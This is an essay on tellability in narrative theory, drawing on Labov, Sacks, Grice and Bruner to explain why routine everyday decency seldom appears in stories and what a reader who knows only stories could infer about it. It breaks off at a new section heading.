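# Tellability and the Underrepresentation of Routine Decency in Narrative

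## Ordinary good conduct and the stories that omit it

Tellability is the quality that makes an event or a story worth telling to a particular audience. Baroni (2011), in *Tellability*, traces the notion to research on storytelling in conversation, from which it spread to narrative of every kind. Most accounts emphasise the unusual. People tell stories about what went wrong or what nobody expected, and pass over what went as usual. Much of what they pass over is decent behaviour, such as holding doors, giving the right change and turning up when they said they would, which rarely becomes the point of a story.

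Imagine an accounts clerk, Ruth, on an ordinary Tuesday. A neighbour holds the lift for her. At the bus stop people let the passengers off before they get on, and a student moves his rucksack so she can sit down. At work she asks a colleague whether an invoice went out on Friday, and he admits he forgot and sends it. A supplier rings at ten, as promised. At lunch somebody passes the salt. In the afternoon she shows a new starter how to unjam the printer, and in the street a boy runs after her with a glove she has dropped. On the way home she stops at the supermarket and joins the queue behind three other people. A man walks past them all, puts his basket on the belt and swears at the cashier when she sends him to the back. Ruth pays, goes home, and returns a casserole dish she borrowed from her sister.

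In the evening her husband asks how her day was. She tells him what the man in the supermarket had in his basket, what he shouted, and what the cashier said back. It is a good story and takes two minutes. She describes the rest of the day as "fine". A full account of the Tuesday would have been just as true, but it would have taken most of the evening, and her husband would have started to wonder what was wrong with her.

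### Routine decency

Most of what Ruth left out was routine decency, meaning expected good conduct that takes only a moment, a little attention or a small sum, such as passing the salt, telling the truth, keeping an appointment or returning a lost item. "Expected" has two senses, which the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun (2024) brings together in *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons*. People demand that others meet certain minimal norms, among which Calhoun counts etiquette, the duties of a job and the proper way to queue. People also predict that others will meet those norms. Someone who hires a babysitter, or sits down in a train full of strangers, presumes without first collecting evidence that these people will behave. Evidence is needed only to argue that a particular person is an exception. A cashier who gives the right change does what he ought to do and what everyone assumed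 he would do, so there is nothing to remark on.

Calhoun separately discusses the readiness to take the initiative and do good that no norm requires. Heroic or self-sacrificing kindness is the extreme form of this readiness, as when a passer-by goes into a river after a stranger's child or a colleague donates a kidney. People readily tell stories about such acts, sometimes for decades. Stories therefore do contain goodness, but they underrepresent the undemanding kind that everyone expects.

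The line between what people may expect of each other and what is extra is not sharp. A parent who sits up all night with a sick child does something hard that everyone expects, and that seldom becomes a story either. The boy with the glove did something easy that Ruth could not quite have counted on. Gunnar Björnsson, who comments on the lectures in Calhoun's book, would draw the line elsewhere, because he holds that people have a standing though defeasible duty to promote the good. On that view, people may expect a good deal of small helpfulness from each other.

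### Narrative and what makes it worth hearing

In *The Narrative Construction of Reality*, the psychologist Jerome Bruner (1991) defines a narrative as "an account of events occurring over time". A full list of Ruth's Tuesday, read out in order, would meet that definition but fail as a story, because some events are not worth telling and listeners find accounts of them pointless. For Bruner, a story worth telling needs a breach, a departure from the expected course of things. Many scholars therefore distinguish between being a narrative and being worth telling, as Baroni explains. A person can wonder whether an event is worth telling before describing it, and a story with all its formal parts in order can still bore its listeners.

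The linguist Neal Norrick, whose work Baroni summarises, describes a lower threshold of tellability that some events are too insignificant to reach. There is also an upper limit, beyond which events are too intimate or too frightening to tell. Routine decency falls at the lower end. The threshold moves with the audience. People tell different stories to someone they see every day than to someone they see once a year, and news that justifies a story today will not justify it tomorrow. The incident with Ruth's glove did not reach the threshold with her husband, but it might have with a father who had spent lunch grumbling about the young.

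### What the hearer already knows

A teller can skip many details because hearers already know them. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson tried to write programs that could understand simple stories, and they found that the programs mostly needed very mundane knowledge. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) called a unit of this knowledge a script. A canonical script is the expected sequence of actions in a familiar situation.

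Their standard example is a meal in a restaurant, which Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* describes in four scenes from the customer's side. The customer goes in, finds a table and sits down. He gets a menu, reads it, decides, and tells the waitress what he wants. The food comes and he eats it. He asks for the bill, tips the waitress, pays the cashier and leaves. Each action makes the next possible. Parts of the sequence can vary, since a cafeteria has no waitress and some diners pay at the table, but Schank considers eating and paying crucial.

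A restaurant meal is a chain of small decencies. The waitress brings what the customer ordered, and the customer pays for a meal he has already eaten. Readers fill in these steps themselves. If they read that John went into a restaurant, ordered a hamburger and found it tasteless, they don't need to be told that he sat down or that the waitress brought the plate. *Scripts*, a short set of notes from UT Austin, gives a clearer example in four sentences, in which John goes to a restaurant, orders a big steak, has forgotten his wallet, and has to wash dishes. Payment is one of the two defining parts of a restaurant meal, but it comes up in this story only because John could not pay.

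People know such scripts well and agree about them. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked Stanford students to list about twenty things that people generally do in a given situation. The 33 students assigned the restaurant mentioned actions 730 times, and only four of those mentions were of an action no one else listed. Paying the bill was among the actions they named most often. Earlier, when the researchers asked for a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures, or to describe their frustration at the wait.

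The same researchers then wrote script-based stories with small mishaps, such as a menu in French that the customer cannot read. Readers later recalled 53 per cent of the mishaps and 38 per cent of the routine actions. In other experiments, readers tended to remember having read routine actions that the text had only implied, which means readers can easily supply such actions when a teller leaves them out.

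The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known formulation of the underlying habit in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He treats talk as a cooperative activity in which participants expect each other to follow certain maxims. Two of these concern quantity. Speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and they should not make their contribution "more informative than is required." Grice compares this to two people mending a car. If I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. A speaker who recites what the hearer can already work out gives more than is required, like someone who hands over six screws.

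When a speaker seems to break a maxim, hearers who assume the speaker is cooperating look for a reason, and Grice called what they infer an implicature. In his opening example, A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank. B replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Nearly every bank employee has stayed out of prison, so B's apparent praise for ordinary honesty insults the friend by making A wonder whether he is the sort of person who steals.

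Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested this reaction with a routine honest act. Participants read short stories, in one of which John comes home with groceries and his flatmate Susan tells another flatmate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" They then rated how often John usually pays, on a scale from never to always that the researchers converted to 0 to 100. People who read the story without Susan's remark put him at about 86, and those who read it with the remark put him at about 72. The drop was nearly the same when "Oh yeah, and" replaced the exclamation mark, but it shrank to about five points with a plain full stop. A remark that John got some apples, which shoppers may or may not do, produced no such drop.

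The effect is modest. At 72, John still seems to be someone who usually pays, and mentioning it without emphasis barely changes that impression. Grice himself called the maxim against saying too much disputable, and Kravtchenko and Demberg point out that speakers are often over-informative without anyone minding. Still, the experiments show that routine decency is awkward to narrate, because omitting it leaves no trace of it in the story, but stressing it makes hearers suspect that it was unusual.

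Grice's theory also assumes a good deal of decency. His first answer to why people follow the maxims, which he calls dull, is that they just do, because they learned to as children and it is much easier to tell the truth than to invent lies. He adds that a driver struggling with a stranded car has some expectation that a passer-by will offer help.

### Occurrence, telling and belief

Three quantities are easy to run together when people talk about what stories omit.

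The base rate of a kind of act is how often it occurs in life, and its telling probability is the chance that someone tells it or writes it down once it has happened. Unequal telling probabilities are enough to give a person who hears only the stories a distorted idea of the base rates. Suppose, in an invented example, that Ruth meets with 4,000 small decencies and 100 pieces of rudeness in a hundred days. She tells her husband about one decency in 400 and every second rudeness. He hears ten stories of decency and fifty of rudeness, a ratio of five to one in favour of rudeness, when she actually met with forty decencies for every rudeness.

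Newspapers are the extreme case. In *The Infra-Ordinary*, an essay that appeared online decades after his death in 1982, the French novelist Georges Perec (2026) wrote, "Railway trains only begin to exist when they are derailed." He complained that the daily papers cover everything except daily life. In the terms above, the telling probability of a derailment is close to one and that of a punctual arrival is close to zero. A reader of the paper still boards the 8.15 without worrying, because she has taken it before. Skewed telling need not produce skewed belief if the hearer has other evidence, as Ruth's husband does from his own Tuesdays.

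The puzzle appears for a reader, human or machine, who has every story ever told but no other source on human life. Speakers skip what their hearers already know, and they did not have this reader in mind. When a story about John eating at a restaurant doesn't mention paying, an ordinary reader assumes that he paid. A reader without a script for restaurants cannot tell whether he paid, whether he walked out, or whether restaurants charge at all. If the story does say that John paid, his friends wonder about him because they know that everyone pays. A reader who doesn't know this has no reason to be surprised and may take the sentence as evidence that people sometimes pay.

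Schank thought that people learn scripts by repeated association, and that someone unfamiliar with a situation cannot be expected to have a script for it. Bower and colleagues allow for vicarious as well as direct experience, so a reader might learn some scripts from stories. Tellers do mention routine actions, but in subordinate positions, to fix a time or a place. Ruth's story about a queue-jumper includes three people waiting their turn and a cashier doing her job, because the offence makes no sense without them. The hard question is how much a reader could learn from such details alone. No human being depends entirely on stories for knowledge of routine conduct, though people come close with distant countries, past centuries and trades they never see practised, and a computer program that has learned only from text comes closer.

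Different kinds of evidence bear on the three quantities. Theories of narrative explain why tellers choose some events over others, and so predict which telling probabilities should be high, but they cannot supply a base rate, which requires observing people. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, for example, used video recordings from eight cultures of people asking each other for small, immediate help, such as passing a utensil. Recordings like these capture acts that participants would not think to report afterwards. However, they cover only requests among people who know each other, and a camera at a dinner table will not show who keeps appointments or tells the truth.

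Researchers can estimate what gets told by recording conversations or counting acts in works of fiction, but to estimate how likely an act is to be told, they also need to know how often that kind of act occurs. Surveys can measure how honest or helpful people believe others to be, but these beliefs are hard to trace to stories, because people also form them from dealing with neighbours and colleagues. Tests of programs trained on text partly avoid this problem, since the programs have no such dealings. But besides stories, their training text usually includes instruction manuals and encyclopaedias, which may contain explicit statements of routine conduct, such as that customers pay.

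## Reportability: Labov and Sacks on what makes an event worth telling

The best-known account of why people tell some events and leave out others began as a by-product of research on speech. In the 1960s the American linguist William Labov wanted to record how people talk when nobody is observing them, which is hard to do with a tape recorder running. The best partial solution he found was to ask people for stories about their own lives, because they slipped back into everyday speech as they told them. Interviewers often asked speakers whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed and, if so, what happened.

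Labov and Joshua Waletzky's *Narrative Analysis* (1967) draws on about 600 interviews, most of them from New York, and prints fourteen of the stories. The speakers were between 10 and 72 years old, and none had finished high school. The paper defines a narrative as a retelling of experience in clauses that follow the order of the events. One of the fourteen stories contains little beyond such clauses. The speaker, who is reluctant to talk about it, says that a person who had drunk too much attacked the speaker, a friend came in, and the friend stopped it.

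Most of the stories have more parts. One speaker remembers a swimming race with the Boy Scouts. He starts with an orientation, which gives the time, the place, the people and what they were doing. Eight or nine boys were swimming up and down a marked course at a pier. In the complicating action, he got a cramp and shouted for help, but the other boys thought he was only trying to catch up and swam on, and he began to go under. He stops here to mention that the scoutmaster was watching and paid no attention. In the resolution, a man who had just walked up jumped over and grabbed him.

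Labov and Waletzky point out that the speaker could have mentioned the scoutmaster much earlier without changing the order of events. By saving him for the moment of going under, the speaker holds up the action where the danger is greatest. They call this evaluation, the parts of a story that show why its events matter. Without it, a story has no clear point. They print part of a young speaker's retelling of an adventure plot, in which one thing just happens after another, and complain of its "confusion and pointlessness".

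Labov (1972), in *The transformation of experience in narrative syntax*, went on to study how children, teenagers and adults in Harlem evaluate what they tell. Johnstone (2016), in *'Oral versions of personal experience'*, lists the devices Labov identified, among them extra detail, repetition, intensifying words, and comparisons with what might have happened instead. All of them help the teller ward off the reaction "So what?" But Baroni quotes an objection from the narrative theorist Gerald Prince that a teller cannot make an event extraordinary by insisting that it was. Something about the event itself has to matter too, and Labov took up that problem thirty years after his paper with Waletzky.

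### Claiming the floor

In his 1997 article *Some further steps in narrative analysis*, Labov bases his concept of reportability on the idea that someone telling a story takes up more of a conversation than other speakers do. He makes this precise using the work of Harvey Sacks, the sociologist who founded conversation analysis. In ordinary talk, a speaker who has finished a sentence cannot control who speaks next. A story takes many sentences, and listeners give small responses along the way, which Sacks counts as turns. The teller is therefore asking to speak again after each response until the story is finished.

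People usually make this request openly. *Narrative as Talk in Interaction* includes a 2015 analysis of a conversation in which the speaker first announces that there is a story and continues only after a listener, Beth, asks what happened.

Labov defines a reportable event as one that justifies handing the floor back to the teller in this way, and a story of personal experience needs at least one. Without one, the teller has broken a social norm by taking other people's time. Ruth's two minutes on the queue-jumper easily meet this requirement, but an evening on the lift, the invoice and the printer would not.

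Labov thinks that every personal story is built around a single most reportable event, the one that is least common and has the greatest effect on the needs and desires of the people in the story. In *Ordinary events* (2004), an essay about a single story, he calls reportability the joint product of an event's frequency and its effect on people's welfare. He gives no scale for either, but if "product" means multiplying rarity by effect, an act that scores close to zero on one scores close to zero overall.

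To rank high in reportability, a good act has to be rare and matter a great deal. Passing the salt is common and trivial. A driver who stops at a pedestrian crossing may save someone's life, but drivers do this all day. Running after a stranger to return a dropped glove is a little unusual, but not much depends on it. A passer-by who pulls a drowning boy out of the water meets both conditions. Three of the fourteen stories in the 1967 paper contain a rescue from violence or drowning, and a fourth, the plot of a television cartoon, has a fisherman saving a pig.

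Labov adds that events involving death, sex and moral indignation are almost always highly reportable. He does not list gratitude. Indignation can make even a minor incident worth telling. In the 1967 paper, the interviewer asks another boy about his most important fight, and the boy describes one with a classmate who stole his glove. The classmate claimed that his father had found it downtown. The boy knocked him into the street and kept hitting him after he had given in. The classmate ran home crying, and his father told him that he had found no glove.

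Ruth never mentioned getting her glove back, but this glove was worth a story because of the theft and the lie. The father in the story acts decently by telling the truth, but his honesty serves to expose his son. Labov and Waletzky class the father's remark as evaluation by a third person, which puts the teller in the right.

The less common an event is, the less likely listeners are to believe it, so Labov proposes as a theorem that reportability is inversely correlated with credibility. A serious story fails if listeners reject it as false, and the teller loses standing that he will need the next time he wants the floor. He must therefore work harder to be believed as the events become more remarkable.

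The theorem is less strict than it sounds, because the argument for it depends only on rarity, and an event can have a great effect without being hard to believe. The death of a sick old man matters enormously to his family, and nobody doubts it. Labov also didn't measure reportability or credibility, though the relation he describes is easy to recognise. Routine decency lies at one extreme of it, since Ruth's account of her Tuesday is easy to believe but would interest nobody.

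### The Norwegian sailor

Labov's main example is a story of about a dozen lines that he recorded in Columbus, Ohio, in 1970. The teller, Harold Shambaugh, was thirty-one and had travelled widely in the service. He was drinking with his shipmates in a bar in Buenos Aires when a Norwegian sailor came over and kept giving him "a bunch o' junk" about sitting with the sailor's woman. Shambaugh turned around, shoved him and told him to go away. The next thing he knew, he was on the floor with blood all over him, and a man was telling him not to move his head because his throat was cut. Labov retold this story for about twenty years, and reports that about a third of any audience draws a sudden breath at the last line.

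The most reportable event is the sailor cutting Shambaugh's throat. Labov argues that to make it believable, the teller must explain how it happened by an earlier event, then explain that event the same way, and so on backwards. The sailor could cut Shambaugh's throat because Shambaugh had turned his back on him. Shambaugh had turned his back because he had rejected the sailor's complaint as baseless and there was nothing more to say. The sailor had come over to complain for no known reason. Before that, Shambaugh and his shipmates were sitting at a table drinking.

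The teller's backward search for causes ends at something so usual that asking for its cause would be silly, and the story begins there. When asked why sailors in port were drinking together, Shambaugh could only reply that it was "the kind of thing we always (usually) do". The orientation therefore consists of expected conduct, which a teller needs to make a cut throat believable. This doesn't settle how much a stranger could infer from such openings about what people usually do.

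A narrator also assigns blame by choosing where to begin the story. Labov pairs Shambaugh's story with remarks by Joe Dignall, a twenty-year-old from Liverpool, who explained that men out drinking there often leave their girlfriends at a table with friends while they stand at the bar. A stranger sits down, buys one of the girlfriends a few drinks, and finds himself in a fight. There may well have been a woman at or near Shambaugh's table, and the Norwegian might have started his version much earlier, with her.

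The causal chain depends partly on the analyst's interpretation. In 1997 Labov treated the turned back as the immediate cause, following the lesson Shambaugh drew afterwards, which was to stand up and hit the next man he shoved. In a chapter in *Telling Stories* (2010), edited by Schiffrin, De Fina and Nylund, he instead chose Shambaugh's refusal to listen, noting that storytellers often say "turn around" when nobody has literally turned.

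Shambaugh also left out that one of the shipmates had hit the Norwegian with a chair and killed him, which Labov learned by asking further questions. A killing is at least as rare as a cut throat that missed the jugular, and it affected the Norwegian more. It would be the most reportable event if Shambaugh had included it, but Labov ranks only the events within a story. Rarity and effect can explain how a teller arranges the events he has chosen, but they do not fully explain the choice, which also depends on how he wants to appear.

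There is some decent behaviour in the bar as well. The man who told Shambaugh not to move gave him sensible advice that required no sacrifice. Since Shambaugh lived, somebody presumably stopped the bleeding and got him to a doctor, but none of that is in the story. The warning is included because both Shambaugh and the listener learn from it what has happened to him. Labov classes its first half as evaluation, and values the speaker as a third person whose words are more objective than those of the two men in the fight. Neither Labov nor Shambaugh remarks on the man's kindness.

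The same thing happens in another of his examples. Jacob Schissel, a New York postman, tells how his brother stabbed him in the head with a knife when they were boys, a few days after their father's death. Schissel ran to the doctor, and in the story the doctor tells him that a little more would have killed him. Presumably the doctor also treated the wound. Like the man in the bar, he is in the story to show how great the danger was.

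### When ordinary care gets into a story

In *Ordinary events*, Labov examines a story that devotes much of its length to small considerate acts. Ellen Laidlaw, a 69-year-old Scottish woman, told it to the linguist Ronald Macaulay in 1978. Her father was ill, and one exceptionally fine afternoon her mother settled him in a basket chair in the garden and took the bus to the shops. She came back on the same bus, and when the conductress remarked that she couldn't have bought much, she said she didn't like leaving him too long. At home the chair was empty, but she supposed he had gone in because of the heat, and then she saw him lying on the settee. She took off her coat, hung it up, put away her shopping bag and made coffee. When she shook him to ask if he wanted some, he fell off the settee, dead. Laidlaw says her mother's mind broke and never recovered.

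Hanging up a coat explains nothing that follows. Labov says that such acts are not reportable in themselves, and that a teller could insert any number of them. Laidlaw might have had her mother undo the buttons and pull her arms out of the sleeves one at a time. These acts slow the story down before the catastrophe, much as a film director does by lingering on somebody unlocking a door, and listeners sense that something terrible is coming.

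The narrator's mother had left a sick man alone, and he may have died while she was out or while she was putting away the shopping. Labov reads the kinder details, such as the good weather, the hurried trip and the conductress's remark, as a loving daughter's defence of her mother against blame. He calls this an integrating story, which plays down guilt, as opposed to a polarizing story, in which the hero keeps all the community's norms and the opponent breaks them.

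In both kinds of story, good conduct can serve as evidence. If the old man had been awake and asked for two sugars, there would have been no reason to tell anyone that his wife had hurried home. People mention routine decency when someone might doubt it, or to show how far another person fell short, but in the cases Labov discusses it is never the event that the story is about.

### Being ordinary, and events beyond telling

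Sacks (1985) offers a further explanation for silence about ordinary days. *On doing “being ordinary”* treats ordinariness as something that people work at. The introduction to his *Lectures on Conversation* traces the piece mainly to a lecture of spring 1970. Part of the work is to report one's day as anybody would, so that an uneventful day comes out as "nothing much". Someone who came home and described the different greens of the grass beside the motorway would strike his friends as odd or affected. Besides the risks Labov describes, of boring people and losing the floor, the teller of a dull story therefore risks his place among normal people. A woman who told her friends each evening how honest everyone had been that day would sound as if she were used to much worse treatment.

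Sacks, by contrast, saw that ordinary events can become worth telling. Baroni reports that he thought people learn what is tellable partly from what others ask to hear and from what circulates as gossip. For example, the neighbours' Saturday shopping trip isn't worth telling unless they are supposed to be getting divorced.

Other events go untold because they are too intimate or frightening, which puts them beyond Norrick's upper limit. Baroni stresses that people do sometimes tell such things, and describes a study of a man disabled in an accident whose account of his daily life is so chaotic and frightening that others prefer not to hear it.

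The speaker in the 1967 paper who didn't like to talk about the attack seems to have been close to this limit. The attack was rare and dangerous, so by Labov's definition it should have been an excellent subject, yet the account is four short clauses without any evaluation. The speaker says almost nothing about the friend who came in and stopped the attack. The friend may have taken a considerable risk, but a listener learns only that she succeeded.

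The upper limit on tellability complicates the claim that stories favour the bad over the good. Some of the worst things people do to each other also go untold, because the victims cannot bear to describe them or nobody will listen. Some of the most demanding kindness probably goes untold in the same way. A man who washes and feeds his dying wife for a year may consider the details private.

### How far the account holds

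Labov concedes that there is "no absolute standard of inherent interest". In a relaxed setting with nothing competing for attention, people may tell thoroughly banal stories, and he thinks almost any event may be reportable at a family dinner, though few would be before a committee of Congress. Even a death can be unreportable at the wrong moment. In *Ordinary events* he cites Macbeth, who hears of his wife's death in the middle of a battle and says that there would have been a time for such a word.

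If a reportable event is whatever justifies taking the floor, and the only sign that it did so is that the listeners put up with it, the definition is nearly circular. Labov gets round this by ranking the events within one story, which an analyst can do with some confidence. But the ranking does not help with ordinary good conduct that never reaches any story. Rarity and effect still give a plausible reason why tellers pass over such conduct, but they do not set a threshold, so nobody can calculate from them how many small kindnesses go untold for each one that someone mentions.

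Labov did not regard his theorems as proved. He says that the study of narrative rarely allows proof, and that his most important evidence is how audiences reacted when he retold the stories. He had chosen those stories for their power, and people had told most of them to an attentive interviewer who wanted to hear about danger. The collection can show how gripping stories work, but it is a poor guide to what people tell each other unprompted.

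According to Johnstone, the most common criticism of Labov's model is that it neglects the listeners. Schegloff, in *Narrative analysis 30 years later*, insists that teller and listeners make an ordinary story together. For example, a wife who keeps asking questions may draw out a story that her husband would have dropped. Researchers who record families and friends find many stories that are not very remarkable.

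What gets told also depends on who is telling. Johnstone found that the American men she studied tended to tell of contests in which they acted alone, while the women's stories more often involved a community of people who helped. One woman described skidding off a snowy road with her grandmother in the car, then asking twice whether her grandmother was hurt. Neighbours noticed that the car had lost its licence plate, and a policeman went back with her to look for it and to check a fence she thought she might have hit. Checking the fence was routine decency, but it became part of a story only because the car had skidded up a six-foot bank.

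### When nobody asks whether it happened

Labov limited his theorems to serious accounts of events that the teller presents as true, leaving out jokes, dreams and tall tales, so fiction needs separate treatment. Mary Louise Pratt supplied some of it in a 1977 book that, as Baroni explains, extended Labov and Waletzky's approach to literature. She applied Grice's cooperative principle to literary works and connected his maxim of relevance with evaluation and point. A novel too must be about something unusual, amusing or terrifying enough to be worth the reader's while. Novelists have reason to worry about this because they ask for about ten hours of attention, compared with the two minutes Ruth asked for, and a bored reader can stop reading without being rude.

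In true stories, the more reportable an event is, the harder it is to believe. If Shambaugh had added a second cut throat to his story, his listeners might have stopped believing in the first. Novelists also need remarkable events, but they don't have to persuade anyone that the events took place. If Labov's account of true stories is right, fiction should therefore drift further from ordinary life than anecdotes do.

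Some of the old restraint survives because readers still want events to make sense. Baroni recalls Aristotle's advice that the events with the greatest effect in a tragedy surprise the audience yet follow from what came before. A novelist who wants that effect still needs causes, and so has some use for an opening in which people behave as usual. Marie-Laure Ryan, whom Baroni quotes, observes that popular literature relies heavily on tellable plots, while high literature often makes art out of what is not tellable.

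Not having to be credible does not by itself push fiction towards wickedness, because it also allows heroes better than anyone the reader has met. A saint who gives away everything he owns is as tellable as a murderer. A man who returns a borrowed ladder on the day he promised is much less tellable, unless something eventful follows, such as an accident on the ladder.

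## Canonicity and breach: Bruner on the norms that stories presuppose

Labov judges whether an event is worth telling by how rare it is and how much it affects people, while Bruner compares the event with what listeners take for granted. People know how a meal or a birthday party is supposed to go, and a story becomes worth telling when something in it goes differently. The two accounts pick out many of the same stories, but Bruner's is more useful for understanding routine decency because it treats ordinary conduct as the background of every story, even when the teller never mentions it.

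### Why a script is not yet a story

In *The Narrative Construction of Reality*, Bruner lists ten features of narrative and calls the fifth "canonicity and breach". A story that only recites a script, such as the usual steps of a restaurant meal, has no point. It has to show somebody breaking the script, which usually stays implicit. Bruner adds that the breach must do violence to the script's "legitimacy", a term he takes from the historian Hayden White. Eating dessert first departs from the restaurant script, but walking out without paying attacks its legitimacy.

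Bruner had placed this idea in a larger theory a year earlier, in *Acts of Meaning* (1990). He used "folk psychology" for the common sense with which members of a culture understand each other, including their ideas of what a loyal wife or a faithful friend does. Hyvärinen (2016), in *Expectations and experientiality*, stresses that this knowledge is normative as well as descriptive. Nobody needs an account of behaviour that fits it, but when somebody departs from it, others want a story that gives a reason, which excuses the departure or at least makes it intelligible.

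In *Trouble with a Capital T*, the rhetoric scholars Althouse and Anderson give an everyday example. Neighbours regard keeping a lawn trimmed as a duty, so nobody would ask a man why he mowed his on Saturday afternoon. If he mowed it at three in the morning, they would expect an explanation. He might mention a hard week at work, a lazy son who needed a lesson, and too much bourbon.

Bruner's *Acts of Meaning* describes an experiment in which kindergarten children heard different versions of a story about a girl's birthday party. In one she blew out the candles on her cake, and in another she put them out with water. When researchers asked about the ordinary version, the children could think of little to say except that it was her birthday. They offered ten times as many elaborations on the version with the water. Since they were answering an adult's question, the experiment is better evidence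 of what children feel a need to explain than of what they would choose to tell.

### Burke's five elements and Trouble

Bruner used the American critic Kenneth Burke's analysis of drama to describe how a breach drives a plot. Burke divided drama into five elements: an Act, the Agent who performs it, the Scene where it happens, the Agency or means, and the Purpose. In Bruner's version, a culture's conventions determine which of these go together. When two of them do not fit, the result is Trouble, which Bruner calls the engine of drama.

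Bruner's example is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's *A Doll's House* (1879). Nora has secretly borrowed money to pay for a journey that saved her husband's life, and forged her father's signature to get it. When her husband finds out, he thinks mainly of his reputation, and she leaves him and their children. Bruner describes her as a rebellious Agent in an inappropriately bourgeois Scene. The Trouble comes from this mismatch, and a different Scene would remove much of it. Today, a married woman taking out a loan in her own name would be too ordinary to be the subject of a play.

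Althouse and Anderson could not find "Trouble" in Burke's *A Grammar of Motives*, the book that Bruner cites for it. When they wrote to Bruner, he suggested that the idea had come up in conversation. They credit him with it. Burke had stressed that acts and agents should be consistent with their scenes, and discussed mismatches in only two places. Bruner kept the principle of consistency but used it as the norm against which a mismatch stands out.

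### Learning a norm from its breach

"A breach presupposes a norm," Bruner writes. If a woman tells her closest friend about a miscarriage and the friend repeats it at a party, people who hear about this recognise a betrayal only because they expect close friends to keep such things private, even if nobody states the rule. A foreigner who saw how appalled they were could learn something about friendship in that country, so a story of betrayal carries information about trust.

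The linguist Livia Polanyi goes further, arguing, in Baroni's summary, that a teller who describes the violation of a norm has to give at least a minimal account of what was normal. Early in *A Doll's House*, for example, Nora's friend Mrs Linde remarks that a wife cannot borrow without her husband's consent. Ibsen's first audience knew the rule, but the plot depends on it, and modern readers who don't know it learn it from her remark.

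Ibsen's play reveals less about the norms that all its characters observe. The Helmers' maid presumably gets her wages, but since nobody withholds them, nobody discusses what employers owe their servants. A reader therefore learns most about norms whose breach causes trouble. This also works against routine decency, because breaking its norms often causes too little trouble to build a plot on. A husband's refusal to pass the salt might make a good scene, but its subject would be the marriage rather than table manners.

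Law shows how much people can learn from breaches alone. Bruner uses it to illustrate how stories accumulate into a tradition, since courts decide new cases in line with similar earlier ones. Law reports consist largely of disputes, yet a student who reads enough of them learns in detail what a seller owes a buyer, because judges state the norm as well as describe its breach. The student does not learn how many sales go through without a dispute, and estimating that from the reports would require assumptions about which cases reach a court.

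"Expected" conduct can mean conduct that people demand or conduct that they predict, and the difference matters here. Bruner points out that breaches are themselves often conventional, and lists the betrayed wife, the cuckolded husband and the fleeced innocent as plights that readers recognise at once. Someone who has met hundreds of betrayed wives in novels can be fairly sure that husbands are supposed to be faithful, but might also conclude that they seldom are.

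Bruner observes that a plot that requires a breach, such as a betrayal, can make a mundane event look like one, which he says is why circumstantial evidence is so dangerous in court. Perhaps the friend at the party said only that the woman was having a difficult month, and the woman, already hurt, told it as a betrayal. A listener who believes her misjudges the friend but still correctly infers the norm that friends keep secrets, because even an unfair accusation of betrayal depends on it.

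### Where people learn the ordinary

If listeners need to know the norm before they can recognise a breach, they must learn it somewhere, and Bruner thinks they learn it partly from stories. A community keeps reconstructing its past, and this shared past gives its members the canon they use to recognise deviations. His work on young children, however, suggests another source that has less to do with stories about trouble.

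With Joan Lucariello, Bruner studied the bedtime monologues of a girl called Emily, recorded when she was between 22 and 33 months old. Hyvärinen reports that Emily began as a storyteller by sticking to what was regular and appropriate in her small world. One monologue describes a whole day. Her mother said it was a proper Friday, not a particular one, and that things happened in the right order and with the right feelings. Bruner and Lucariello called Emily's achievement almost "a triumph of ordinariness". The psychologist Katherine Nelson adds that children usually learn to tell about exceptions only from the age of five or six.

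Emily seems to have learned the ordinary by living through it, and presumably from hearing her parents talk about what would happen next. She described it years before the age at which Nelson expects children to tell stories of exceptions. She had no listeners to bore, so the pressures that Labov and Sacks describe did not keep her from reciting the obvious. This evidence comes from one talkative child, though. Hyvärinen also sees no reason to think that people finish learning the ordinary at five. Adults learn new routines when they start a job, for example.

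The monologues fit Bruner's own criterion slightly awkwardly. He and Lucariello describe them as routine turned into story, but by that criterion an account of a normal Friday has no point. In a later lecture, *The Reality of Fiction* (2005), Bruner calls the grasp of narrative structure "virtually inborn" and says that children can follow stories about an upset and its repair as soon as they have the language. This is compatible with Nelson's finding, because following a story is easier than telling one.

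In the same lecture Bruner discusses Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from the age of nineteen months. Once she had grasped what a story was, she could make up stories about sights and sounds she had no direct access to. Bruner concludes that narrative lets people make sense of the world with very little experience, or none. Keller's case does not show that a reader could understand people through stories alone, because she ate with other people every day and had plenty of first-hand experience of how they treated her.

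Adults also describe the ordinary when they have a reason to. The linguist Alexandra Georgakopoulou found that stories about the near future were by far the most common type in the conversations of the group she studied. People arranging an evening together, for example, go through the events they expect in order. Hyvärinen is unsure whether such plans should count as stories. Baroni notes that breach also matters less to a witness before a judge than to someone telling an anecdote to amuse. A witness giving an alibi may have to describe an uneventful evening in detail.

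### Scripts as the background of stories

Hyvärinen's main objection concerns two claims in *Acts of Meaning*. Bruner says that folk psychology, the knowledge of what people normally do, is itself organised as narrative. He also says that people construct narratives only when somebody violates the norms of folk psychology. If both claims hold, the norms consist of narratives, and each of those narratives must depart from some further norm. Even an account of a normal Friday would have to describe a departure from what is normal.

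Hyvärinen prefers the solution of the narrative theorist David Herman, who describes the canonical layer as scripts. A script has a sequence, as a story does, but it belongs to no single occasion and contains no surprise. Tellers need both scripts and departures from them. Hyvärinen (2008), in *"Life as Narrative" Revisited*, had already used this distinction against theorists who say that people "live out" narratives. In his view, people live out something closer to a cultural script, and actual stories come when life fails to follow it. This solution requires little change to Bruner's account, since he wrote in 1991 that scripts are a necessary background to narrative but do not by themselves make something a narrative.

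The distinction also helps to explain what a library of stories lacks. Ruth learned how a supermarket queue works by standing in queues. Her knowledge is of a sequence rather than a collection of stories, and she uses it whenever she tells or hears a story about someone who pushed in. A reader who has only the stories must infer the sequence from the occasions when someone broke it. Hyvärinen remarks that tellers seldom describe the canonical background in detail. He expects that a researcher who asked people to tell everything that happened yesterday would usually get a dull chronicle, which would be a far better record of routine decency than the stories they would rather tell.

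### Surprise, wrongdoing and conflict

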